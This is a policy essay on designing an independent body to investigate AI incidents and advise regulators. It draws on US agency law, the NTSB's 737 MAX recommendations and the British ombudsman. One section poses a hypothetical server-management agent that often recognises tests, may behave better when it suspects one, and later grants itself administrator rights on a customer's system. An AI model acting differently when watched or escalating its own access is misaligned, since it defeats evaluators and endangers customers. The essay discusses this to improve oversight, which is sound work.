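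Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump dismissed her in March 2025 without claiming she had done anything wrong. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from such dismissals.

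The ruling matters less for a body that can only recommend. The majority acknowledged that an office created by Congress does not necessarily have executive power. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to seek remedies in court with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The justices did not say where the boundary lies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court's view is that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A published recommendation probably does not meet that test, but a subpoena to a private company such as OpenAI might.

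Congress can therefore still write job protection for members into a bill for an AI oversight body, with a reasonable chance that courts will uphold it. Each power Congress gives the body lowers that chance. If the body could fine developers or order a model off the market, the president could almost certainly fire its members at will, which is another reason to keep it advisory. The NTSB is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a new AI body would be because it also hears appeals from pilots and sailors against penalties, and the Supreme Court treats that kind of judging as executive power.

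An investigator who can go straight to a judge to enforce a subpoena gets AI logs before they disappear. But the Court treats the discretion to bring lawsuits as central to executive power, so giving the body this access carries a legal risk. The 2023 draft for the cyber board avoided that risk by leaving enforcement to the attorney general, who serves the president and might be slow to pursue evidence that embarrassed the administration. Direct access to a judge seems worth the risk if the statute limits it to enforcing the body's own demands for evidence.

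Drafters should also plan for the possibility that the Court strikes down the members' protection against dismissal. In earlier cases it did this and left the rest of the agency's law in force. An AI body could therefore keep its full subpoena power while the president could replace its members at will.

### Choosing members and keeping them

The usual American method is presidential nomination with Senate approval, which at least forces candidates to answer questions in public. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, would instead have the heads of NIST, CISA, the NSA and two departments choose the members of an AI Risk Board inside NIST. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some affiliated with developers. This method may suit a board whose task is to devise tests and good practice, but it would be a poor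 way to fill an oversight body, because the body would be examining some of the officials who appointed its members.

Staggered terms are meant to stop one president from choosing the whole board, but if the terms are short, a president can still choose most of it. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a president fills four of the five seats in a single four-year term without dismissing anyone. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, a president fills two. However, AI changes so quickly that a member's technical knowledge would be outdated well before a ten-year term ended. This would be acceptable if the staff did the technical work and the members mainly judged whether the evidence supported the findings.

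Limits on party membership also have a gap. A board with three Republicans and two empty seats would comply with both the cap in Markey's bill and the NTSB's identical rule.

Congress could at least make dismissals slower and more public by requiring written reasons in advance. It already requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before a president removes an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving either. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

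The Congressional Research Service suggests other tools that remain available after *Slaughter*, including quorums and supermajority votes. If four of five members had to approve each report, the president's three members could not publish alone. But a president who wanted no reports could dismiss two members and leave their seats empty. For an investigative body, failing to publish is usually the greater danger, so a low quorum and simple majorities are safer. The law should also let career staff continue open cases, preserve evidence and publish factual reports when the board has no quorum. This protection is uncertain, because the Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appoint.

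### Where it sits and who pays

DFRLab recommended leaving the cyber board inside Homeland Security for now and making it independent later, as Congress did with the NTSB. The events of 2025 weaken that advice, since the board never became independent. A body inside a department can work where convention restrains ministers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, for example, is part of the Department for Transport, and its chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary.

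In the United States, the body might be better protected in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not use executive power, but a body that investigates and recommends has little need of it. *Buckley* described investigative powers as an aid to Congress's own work. However, the body would depend on Congress. The majority in *Slaughter* warned that agencies insulated from the president tend to become more subservient to legislators, and a hostile committee chairman could cut the body's budget or press it to investigate companies he dislikes. Agencies may also resist handing classified files to another branch. Dependence on Congress still looks like the better risk for a body that will often criticise the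 administration's handling of AI.

Funding and staffing constraints can weaken an investigative body even when no one intends them to. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that its annual funding rose from $129.3 million in 2023 to $145 million in 2025. But its staff fell from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025, as people retired or left during a government-wide hiring freeze. About 74% of its budget goes to employees, so any other large expense threatens investigations. The agency must now move its headquarters, which will cost $42 million, and it warned that it would have to cut safety staff significantly without extra money for the move.

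An AI oversight body should be exempt from general hiring freezes and able to carry money over for several years. The NTSB must send its budget requests to Congress at the same time as it sends them to the White House, which lets legislators see what the administration cut. A levy on developers would spare taxpayers the cost, but if companies could bargain over the amount, they would gain influence over their own investigator.

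### What members may own

Federal officials may not work on matters in which they have a financial interest. The rule is hard to apply in AI because the people who know most about frontier models often hold shares in the companies that build them. The shares may be worth millions, and employees of a private company can usually sell them only when the company permits it. Withdrawing from cases about a former employer would not be enough, since a damaging report on OpenAI could raise the value of shares held by a former Anthropic employee.

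Warner's bill would require members to disclose their financial ties publicly and to recuse themselves when they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". A member with shares in a rival of the developer under investigation could argue that any benefit was indirect. A simpler rule would bar members and lead investigators from owning any stake in a developer or its main suppliers, except through diversified funds, and would exclude candidates who cannot sell such stakes.

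Jobs after government service create a similar problem. An investigator who hopes to join Google next year may go easy on it now. A two-year ban on working for any company she investigated would reduce the temptation, but there are so few large developers that it would also bar her from much of her field. Paying part of her salary during the ban would make the job easier to fill.

### Competing with AI developers for staff

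The maximum salary on the main federal pay scale was $197,200 in 2026. The NTSB's budget law also limits what it can pay an individual outside expert to the daily equivalent of the scale's top grade. OpenAI's average stock award was about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. That would cover a year's salary and benefits for about six NTSB employees, at an average of about $241,000 each.

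Public bodies can still recruit good people. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading developers while advertising technical posts at up to about £145,000. Some people want to do public work, and investigators need skills other than the ability to train the best model, such as reconstructing events from logs and interviewing engineers. Congress could also put the body on a separate pay scale, as it has for several financial regulators.

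Secondments, in which another employer lends a specialist for a year or two, bring in current knowledge quickly. Universities are the best source of secondees. Someone seconded from a developer would know more about its systems, but would return to a company that the body may soon investigate, or whose competitor it has just criticised. Developers' employees should therefore take part only as staff of a party to the investigation, without access to drafts.

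Contracted evaluators such as METR can expand a team after a major incident, and the cap on individual experts' pay does not apply to a contract with an organisation. But many of these evaluators depend on developers for early access to models, and some may also supply the evaluators whom developers have agreed to embed in their companies. Permanent staff should lead every case, choose the evidence and write the findings, both because of these ties and because they remember what the last investigation missed.

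### A sample cost

The NTSB opens more than 1,300 domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones. Its $145 million works out to about $112,000 per domestic case, but this average mixes minor accidents involving light aircraft with airline disasters that occupy large teams for a year or more. The breakdown of its 2027 budget request is a better guide. The table gives staff numbers as full-time equivalents and leaves out the cost of moving headquarters.

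| Part of the NTSB | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation investigations | 132 | $39.9 million |
| Rail, pipeline and hazardous materials investigations | 49 | $15.3 million |
| Highway investigations | 36 | $11.1 million |
| Marine investigations | 23 | $6.9 million |
| Research and engineering | 48 | $17.0 million |
| Everything else, including management, lawyers and computing | 157 | $54.8 million |

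Suppose an AI body opened ten full investigations a year and each took 18 months. It would have 15 open at once and, with four full-time investigators on each, would need 60 investigators. The NTSB's four investigating offices employ 54% of its staff, and at the same proportion the AI body would employ about 111 people. At the NTSB's average of $326,000 per employee for all costs, it would need about $36 million a year. Paying each investigator $250,000 more to compete with developers would raise the total to about $51 million, excluding secure laboratories and computing.

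The number of investigators per case is the weakest assumption. Assigning six to each case would raise the total cost to about $77 million, and the body would still fully investigate fewer than a quarter of the roughly 45 disclosed incidents a year that reach an outside party. Both this total and the original estimate are below the $100 million a year that the June draft of the federal AI bill proposed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

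### How to tell that independence is slipping

A body can lose its independence without any change to its statute. The earliest warning sign is often its choice of cases. For example, an AI body might investigate developers every year but never examine how officials handled an alert. Long vacancies in one party's seats are another warning sign, particularly when the president has nominated no one to fill them.

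If publication is delayed after the members' final vote, somebody outside the body may be editing the report. The 2023 draft would have made this easy, because every report went to the secretary first. A law would expose such interference if it required publication within, say, 14 days of the vote, with any outside request for changes attached.

Staff throughout AI leave for higher pay, but it is a bad sign if lead investigators resign during a case or join the company they were investigating. If recommendations become so general that no recipient could object, the members may be avoiding conflict, although the cyber board's broad advice on Log4j could equally have come from inexperience. Comparing the published recommendations with the staff's original proposals would help show which explanation is right, so the body should keep those proposals and release them after a few years.

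## Questioning technical judgement without replacing it

An oversight body with good evidence and secure staff still has to decide how far to challenge the regulator's specialists. It will miss bad reasoning if it only checks whether officials followed the correct steps, but deciding every technical issue again would make it a second regulator that nobody holds responsible for the results.

It can ask four questions about a regulator's decision:

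- Procedure: did the regulator take the steps that its rules require?
- Evidence: did it have enough reliable evidence for a decision of this kind?
- Reasoning: do its conclusions follow from that evidence?
- Merits: was the decision right?

Answering the question about merits is called merits review, which means deciding afresh whether a technical decision was right.

### Where an advisory body should stop

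An advisory body should closely question the regulator's procedure, evidence and reasoning, where it can prove its criticisms with documents, and leave the merits of the decision to the regulator. Whether a risk was worth taking also depends on costs, benefits and how much danger the public will tolerate. Investigators have usually not studied these, and the regulator is accountable to the legislature for balancing them.

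The line is hard to keep to because "enough evidence" depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator approves an AI agent after 300 test runs without a failure. If the runs resemble real use, 300 rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and 3,000 would rule out one above about 0.1%. 300 runs may be plenty for an agent that sorts email, but they are far too few for one that controls part of a power grid. An investigator who calls 300 runs insufficient is therefore judging how much risk is acceptable, which is part of the merits of the decision.

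Investigators can largely avoid this by using the regulator's own standard. If the regulator has published a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, 300 runs without a failure are too few to show that the agent meets it, and investigators can point this out without choosing a limit themselves. If the regulator has no limit, investigators can report that it approved the agent without deciding how much risk to accept, and recommend that it set and publish a limit.

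Journalists will probably treat any flaw an oversight body finds in a regulator's reasoning as proof that the decision was wrong, although a regulator can reach the right decision for bad reasons. The oversight body's report should explain whether the flaw could have changed the outcome.

### The British bar on questioning merits

The UK's parliamentary ombudsman investigates complaints that government bodies have treated people unjustly. The *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967* gives the ombudsman the High Court's powers to summon witnesses and demand documents, except Cabinet papers. But under section 12(3), the Act does not authorise or require the ombudsman to "question the merits of a decision taken without maladministration" when the law left that decision to the body's discretion.

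The Act does not define maladministration. Richard Crossman, the minister who introduced the bill, gave examples including bias, neglect, delay, incompetence and arbitrariness. Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration* quotes Lord Denning's view that the list is "clearly open-ended" but covers only how officials reach a decision. He was interpreting the matching rule for local government, and thought an ombudsman who finds no maladministration "must go no further".

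The bar therefore protects a decision only if officials took it properly, and a finding that they ignored important evidence removes the protection. LGSCO's *Joint Working Manual* tells staff of the local government and parliamentary ombudsmen that they cannot question a decision just because they might have decided differently, but it does not bar them from ever questioning a professional's decision. The foreword to Kirkham's survey of the parliamentary ombudsman's first 40 years credits the "malleable" idea of maladministration with letting the role grow.

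Parliament can also allow an ombudsman to review the merits of professional decisions. Northern Ireland's complaints commissioner could not examine doctors' treatment of patients until a 1997 amendment extended the office's remit to the merits of clinical decisions, according to a UK Supreme Court judgment. The rest of the UK had already made a similar change. Merits review is easier in medicine because doctors have many accepted standards of care, and an ombudsman can ask a doctor from another hospital for an opinion. Frontier AI has few settled standards, and many of its experts have worked for the companies involved.

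The British wording has a serious weakness for AI, because officials who carefully follow a bad rule may not have committed maladministration. The founding law of an AI oversight body should therefore let the body question the regulator's rules and guidance as well as how officials applied them.

### The duty to consider feasibility

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the US Energy Department on its nuclear weapons sites, may criticise technical decisions freely, but it must consider whether any remedy it recommends is technically and economically feasible. Its then chairman explained to Congress how members apply this duty (Winokur, 2013).

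A remedy is technically feasible if engineers could carry it out using "generally accepted scientific and engineering principles". To judge economic feasibility, the board compares the rough costs of different approaches without using a cost-benefit formula. It recommends only what it considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. Courts have held that, unless a statute requires it, cost cannot be weighed against reaching that level of safety.

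Congress gave the Secretary of Energy the burden of proving that a recommendation is infeasible. Winokur's practical reason for this was that only the department can estimate the costs accurately. If the board had to prove that each remedy was affordable, the department could defeat a recommendation by withholding its figures.

The board's advice on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos shows how the duty works. New estimates had shown that an earthquake could shake the building much harder than its operators had expected. In 2009, the board described the danger to the public and called for immediate and long-term action. Possible remedies included keeping less plutonium in the building, storing it in stronger containers, improving the ventilation or replacing the facility. The board left the choice and the timetable to the Secretary.

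By early 2013 the board had issued 57 recommendations, and no Secretary had rejected one as technically infeasible. Winokur took this as evidence that the board had followed Congress's guidance. But only ten of the 57 called for specific physical actions, such as installing equipment, and it is hard to call a recommendation infeasible if it leaves the method open.

Copying this duty into an AI law would need care, because AI has few generally accepted engineering principles and a developer could call almost any new safeguard infeasible. The law should make clear that a body can recommend research to develop a method that does not exist yet.

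### The 737 MAX recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB challenged a central technical judgement behind the Boeing 737 MAX without redesigning the aircraft. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, followed the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Both crashes began when a sensor misread the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The false reading activated MCAS, software that adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If the pilots corrected it with their trim switches while the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

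Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, act immediately and need no exceptional skill to correct it. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and the FAA's guidance allowed them.

Boeing also used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the tail moved as MCAS would move it. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other warnings that such a fault would cause. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts told the crew that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Indonesian flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous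 flight. They switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, switched it off again when the problem returned, and landed safely.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots. When the NTSB released the report, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it did not analyse the actions of the pilots in the crashes. The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. They were interim because the crash investigations, led by Indonesia and Ethiopia, were still open.

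| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that a fault could cause, and reduce the risks it finds | Whether to change the design, the pilots' procedures or their training |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners | The same choice |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about the problem | How they respond |
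| A-19-13 | Develop methods to check assumptions about pilots' responses | Which methods |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into its rules and guidance | The wording of the rules |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most | The content of the standards |
| A-19-16 | Require such systems on airliners | The technology and the timetable |

The NTSB asked whether the simulator tests supported these assumptions, and then whether the FAA guidance they matched was sound. If it had asked only about procedure, it might have found little to criticise, because the assumptions were consistent with that guidance. It did not tell Boeing how many sensors MCAS should use or say whether the aircraft should return to service. Its recommendation to require new systems on airliners comes closest to replacing the FAA's judgement, but the FAA would first write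 the standards with advice from industry and specialists in human performance.

The NTSB also judged the FAA by standards that the agency had already accepted, which made the criticism hard for the FAA to dismiss as an outsider's ideas. One FAA rule requires alerts to be intelligible even when several appear at once. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

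The report did not reveal that two Boeing pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. Boeing admitted this in January 2021, in an agreement with US prosecutors. Better methods for checking assumptions would not have prevented the deception, so investigators also have to ask whether the regulator received honest evidence.

### An adviser inside the regulator

Some regulators have independent specialists who advise them before they decide. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has done this for US nuclear power since the 1950s. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024), the committee's charter was to advise the commission on reactor hazards and to review each application for certain construction permits and operating licences.

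Such a committee can give an opinion on the merits because the regulator has not yet decided and remains free to disagree. Its specialist members can raise doubts while a design is still cheap to change. But the regulator and the president have considerable control over the committee's work.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum (White House, 2025). When reviewing permits and licences, the committee was to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. In November 2026 the commission published a rule to carry this out. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the commission would no longer have to send licence renewals to the committee. The committee would also lose its three-yearly reviews of the commission's safety research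 and its right to propose a new rule and receive a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the commission receives significant objections by 17 December.

The idea of focusing the committee's limited time is older than the order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a group that promotes advanced reactors, recommended that the committee concentrate on novel issues that matter for safety. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former commissioner, told Congress that he had valued the committee's second opinions but thought it could work more efficiently (House Energy Subcommittee, *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*). The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the rule as a way to focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

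The expected savings are small, at about $390,000 a year on one of the commission's estimates. Faster licensing could be worth far more, but the change also reduces safety by an amount that is harder to measure. The assumptions that failed on the 737 MAX were ones Boeing had used on every model, and MCAS extended an existing system on an updated version of an old aircraft. A committee limited to novel issues could easily have passed over those assumptions.

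In November 2026, the House passed a bill that would write limits on the committee into law (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Representative Diana Harshbarger, a supporter, said the bill would focus the committee on safety issues it had not previously acted on (House Energy Subcommittee, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*). That could discourage members from revisiting an old assumption when new evidence appears. Democrats had objected in July to limiting independent reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

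Losing the right to propose rules may matter even more. The NTSB's most useful work on the 737 MAX was asking the FAA to change guidance that affected every airliner. An AI regulator would benefit from a similar committee of specialists, but it would still need an investigator whose agenda it does not control.

### How to draft a recommendation

Investigators can make their advice easier to check by separating facts, inferences and recommendations. The NTSB's 737 MAX report has a section for each. The NTSB stated as fact that Boeing did not simulate the extra alerts, and Boeing could disprove this with a test record. The NTSB then inferred that the alerts affected the pilots' responses, which the FAA could challenge with other research. The FAA could also accept both claims and still prefer a different remedy than the NTSB recommended. If investigators mix the three, a regulator can use one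 doubtful inference as a reason to dismiss the whole report.

A recommendation should normally state the intended outcome and leave the means to the recipient, who knows more about costs and side effects. The outcome must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the recipient has achieved it. Investigators should name a remedy only when the evidence shows that the alternatives would fail, and should include that evidence.

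The people whose work a report criticises should see the findings before publication, because they may know of a document or test that the investigators missed. According to PolicyRisk's *Board Recommendations*, the nuclear safety board must send the Secretary of Energy a draft and its supporting data at least 30 days before making a final recommendation, except in an emergency or when the matter is classified. The Secretary can comment but cannot veto the recommendation.

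A recipient invited to comment on a draft report can press for softer criticism. An AI oversight body should therefore ask only for factual corrections, set a short deadline, and publish the comments with a list of the changes it made in response.

Members who disagree should publish their reasons, as NTSB members can. They should say whether they dispute a fact, an inference or the proposed remedy. If two of five members think the evidence is too weak, the regulator should know that before it rewrites a rule. Dissents give a reluctant regulator an excuse to reject a recommendation, but without them members may settle their differences by agreeing on vague wording.

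### An AI example

Suppose a regulator with the power to block releases approves an AI agent that will manage companies' servers. The developer argues that the agent is safe because it stayed within its permissions in all 2,000 test tasks. Six months later the agent gives itself administrator rights on a customer's system, and an oversight body investigates.

AI models can sometimes recognise a test, for example because its company names are obviously invented, and they may behave better when they recognise one. The investigators search the agent's reasoning traces and find that in 600 of the 2,000 tasks it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Neither the developer nor the regulator had looked for this. The investigators could answer the four questions as follows.

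| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Procedure | The regulator's rules required it to review the developer's test results, and it did |
| Evidence | The regulator did not know how many tasks the agent had mistaken for real work |
| Reasoning | The safety argument assumed that the agent would behave in the same way whether or not it suspected a test. Nobody had checked this |
| Merits | Approval may still have been reasonable, because customers could limit and monitor the agent. The body leaves this to the regulator |

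More tests would not have solved the problem. If all 2,000 tasks resembled real use, finding no failures would put the failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Leaving out the 600 suspicious tasks raises that limit only to about 0.21%. But neither figure is reliable, because the agent may have recognised many of the other 1,400 tasks as tests without writing that it had. Boeing made much the same mistake when it tested how pilots responded to the tail's movement without the alarms that would accompany it.

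A recommendation that takes over the regulator's job might read:

> The regulator should withdraw its approval until the developer has trained the agent to stop commenting on tests.

With this recommendation, the investigators decide whether the agent may stay on the market, although they have not studied its benefits or the customers' safeguards. The remedy is also a bad one, because the agent could learn to stop writing about its suspicions while still acting on them, and investigators would lose the evidence that revealed the problem.

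A recommendation that is too vague to matter might read:

> The regulator should work with developers to make testing more robust and realistic.

The regulator could accept this the same day, hold two meetings and change nothing. Nobody could later show that it had failed to comply.

A better version would be:

> The regulator should require the developer to show how often the model recognises a test, and whether this changes its behaviour, before accepting the test as evidence of how the model will behave in use. If the developer cannot show this, the regulator should publish the other evidence it relies on. The regulator should reassess this agent first.

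An outsider could check whether the regulator had done this by reading its next few approvals. The developer could choose its own method, such as comparing how the agent behaves on obvious tests and on disguised copies of customers' tasks. The regulator could still confirm its approval if it had other good evidence, such as records from customers who monitor the agent closely.

The recommendation also avoids requiring proof that a model never recognises a test. Such proof might be impossible because researchers have no generally accepted method for measuring how often this happens. The investigators could separately recommend that the regulator work with developers and outside researchers to create such methods, much as the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

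This version of the recommendation leaves the regulator free to rely on any test, but calls for proof of an assumption on which the whole safety argument depends. Some regulators would complain, with some justification, that even this goes too far because it affects what they may count as evidence.

### Does restraint protect captured regulators?

Critics of this approach worry about regulators that have become too close to the industry they supervise. If an oversight body never reviews the merits of decisions, such a regulator could approve a dangerous model and escape criticism by keeping good records.

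Capture will often show in how the regulator handles evidence. It may accept a developer's claims without checking them while demanding strong proof from outside critics. An oversight body that reads many of the regulator's files can compare how the regulator treats each side. Bias is also on Crossman's list of maladministration, so under the British rule a finding of bias would remove the decision's protection.

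The difficult case is a captured regulator that openly sets a lax limit and reasons well from it. Suppose it allows one failure per 1,000 tasks, and companies use an AI agent for 10 million tasks a year. The investigators can report that the limit permits about 10,000 failures a year and describe what a typical failure does. They do not have to decide whether that is acceptable, because legislators and the public can read the figure and object. If legislators do not care, the limit will stay, but a recommendation to tighten it would probably not have changed it either.

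### Can generalists read specialist evidence?

Specialists worry that investigators will misunderstand the evidence and publish wrong conclusions with confidence. An advisory body's mistake does less direct damage than a regulator's, because the recipient can refuse the advice. But a nervous regulator may follow bad advice to avoid a public argument, and its staff will stop taking the investigators seriously after a few obvious errors.

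Investigators need enough expertise to see which assumption a decision depends on. They do not always need to be leading experts, because asking for the test that supports an assumption is easier than designing the system. The party system can supply people who know the technology, while permanent staff should include specialists in statistics and experimental design. Outsiders sometimes notice things an industry has stopped questioning, such as whether pilots in a simulator face the same alarms as they would in a real emergency.

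The British ombudsman is a generalist but has investigated highly specialised regulators. *Rapp v The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (Andrews, 2015) concerned a report that found maladministration by Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England. In 2008 Ann Abraham, then the ombudsman, made ten findings of maladministration in the supervision of Equitable Life, an insurer that had closed to new customers in 2000. Actuaries advised her, and some of her findings were against the government's own actuaries, who had not properly checked how the insurer calculated what it owed.

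Even good advisers will miss some mistakes, so the body also needs a way to correct a published report. The NTSB lets parties to an investigation, and others with a direct interest, ask it to reconsider its findings if they have new evidence or can show an error. An AI oversight body should accept such requests from anyone, because someone who works for neither the developer nor the regulator may be the one to notice that investigators have misread a log.

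## Making recipients answer

After the members of an oversight body vote for a recommendation, the recipient decides whether to act on it. The body sends the recommendation, waits for a reply, judges whether the reply would deal with the danger, and keeps asking until it decides to close the file. At the US Chemical Safety Board, staff assess the replies and the members vote on the status of each recommendation, according to the board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. By 2017 the board had issued 788 recommendations and closed 599.

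Investigators sometimes close a recommendation even though the recipient did not do what they asked. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the NTSB sent the FAA 25 recommendations. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in February 2026 that the agency had closed ten of them with the label "unacceptable action".

A legal duty to respond makes it unlawful for recipients to ignore a recommendation and gives legislators a written response to ask about, though recipients can still disagree.

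### Three American duties

The table compares the duties in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which covers the NTSB; the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*; and *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, which covers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

| | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | Nuclear facilities board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Secretary of Transportation | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); Secretary of Labor | Secretary of Energy |
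| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days | 45 days after publication; the board may allow 45 more |
| Reasons | For any part refused | For any part refused, and for any change to the board's timetable | For the final decision, if the Secretary first rejects any part |
| After acceptance | Secretary proposes a timetable | Agency starts a rulemaking or issues orders | Plan within 90 days; a year to finish it or explain the delay |
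| Who tells Congress | Secretary, in a yearly report on airline recommendations | Board, when it sends each recommendation and in a yearly report | Secretary, after a final decision that follows a rejection |
| Severe threats | No special route | No special route | The President decides |

The Secretary of Transportation must adopt a recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse it. Any acceptance must include dates, which a senator can later compare with what happened. Without dates, an agency can accept a recommendation and never act on it. The Chemical Safety Board can set its own timetable in a recommendation, and an agency that wants to go more slowly must explain why.

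The Energy Secretary may have to decide twice on a recommendation. If he rejects it, the board either reaffirms or revises it, and he then has 30 days to make a final decision and send his reasons to six congressional committees. By then the board has had a chance to answer his first reasons in public. If he decides that a remedy is impracticable because of its cost, he must report that to the President and the committees, which puts the budgetary reason on record. The procedure is slow, however. Even if the Secretary accepts at once and nobody asks for extra time, it takes more than 17 months: 30 days for comments on a draft, 45 for the reply, 90 for the plan and a year to carry it out.

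None of these provisions sets a penalty for a late or empty reply. In September 2002 the Chemical Safety Board asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to tighten its rules on reactive chemicals. OSHA's 180 days to reply ran out around 20 March 2003. As of 4 April, it had not replied and was unlikely to face a penalty, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003).

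The dispute over the 2002 recommendations was still going a decade later. After a fertiliser plant exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, Senator Barbara Boxer asked an EPA official why his agency had not carried out the recommendations. He answered, in essence, that the EPA interpreted them differently (Safety+Health's *Sen. Boxer knocks EPA’s actions on CSB recommendations*). If a recipient had to say at the start what it thinks a recommendation requires, it would find that answer harder to give 11 years later.

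These duties also apply only to the officials Congress named. The U.S. Code's *Responses to safety recommendations* gives the head of the Coast Guard a separate duty to respond within 90 days. The NTSB can address a recommendation to an airline, a manufacturer or the Army, but the transport secretary's duty does not cover them.

### The English rule on findings

English courts distinguish between rejecting an investigator's findings and rejecting its recommendations. In March 2006 the parliamentary ombudsman criticised Department for Work and Pensions leaflets that had encouraged people to stay in company pension schemes. The leaflets did not warn that members' pensions were at risk if a scheme closed without enough money, as Landmark Chambers' *R Bradley and others v Secretary of State for Work Pensions* recounts. The minister rejected her findings, and members of failed schemes took him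 to court.

The ombudsman argued that the minister had to treat her findings as correct unless a court overturned them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but it held that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject a finding and may not do so just because he prefers another view, even a rational one (WLR Daily's *R (Bradley and others) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008)). A minister who refuses the remedy that the ombudsman recommends must instead justify the refusal "in the parliamentary arena", according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*. In *Equitable Members Action Group* (2009), the High Court confirmed that the cogent reasons test applies directly only to findings, and conceded that the test is not precise.

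An AI law could adopt this rule by requiring any recipient that disputes a finding to publish its evidence. But the rule cannot help when a recipient accepts every finding and still does not act, as the FAA nearly did in 2026.

### Collision warnings before 2025

Since January 2020, aircraft in most controlled US airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position. The FAA does not require ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts, shows pilots the aircraft around them, and can sound a warning in the cockpit.

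The NTSB has wanted something like ADS-B In for most of its existence. After an airliner and a small plane collided near Shelbyville, Indiana, in 1969, killing 83 people, the NTSB recommended a collision-avoidance system for all civil aircraft. Homendy told senators that the FAA took another two decades, and an order from Congress, to introduce one. The NTSB called for ADS-B In specifically in 2008.

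The NTSB raised the matter again after a fatal collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019. The FAA replied that traffic-alerting systems "contribute to aviation safety" but declined to write a rule, and by 2024 it had decided not to add ADS-B requirements "at this time" (Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*). These refusals had little consequence for the FAA when it sent them, but a year later they were evidence that the agency had known about the remedy and turned it down.

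On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB later simulated the accident with ADS-B In on board and found that the jet's crew would have heard a first alert 59 seconds before the collision and a second at 35 seconds (NTSB, 2026). Homendy testified that the jet's crew actually had 19.5 seconds of warning, and that the helicopter's crew had none but would have had 48 seconds with ADS-B In.

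She also told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried the equipment. The simulation shows when the alerts would have sounded, but not how the crews would have responded. The NTSB had criticised Boeing for relying on an untested assumption about how pilots respond to alerts, so its own claim deserves the same caution. Still, nearly a minute's warning would have given both crews a much better chance of avoiding the accident.

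### From the collision to Congress

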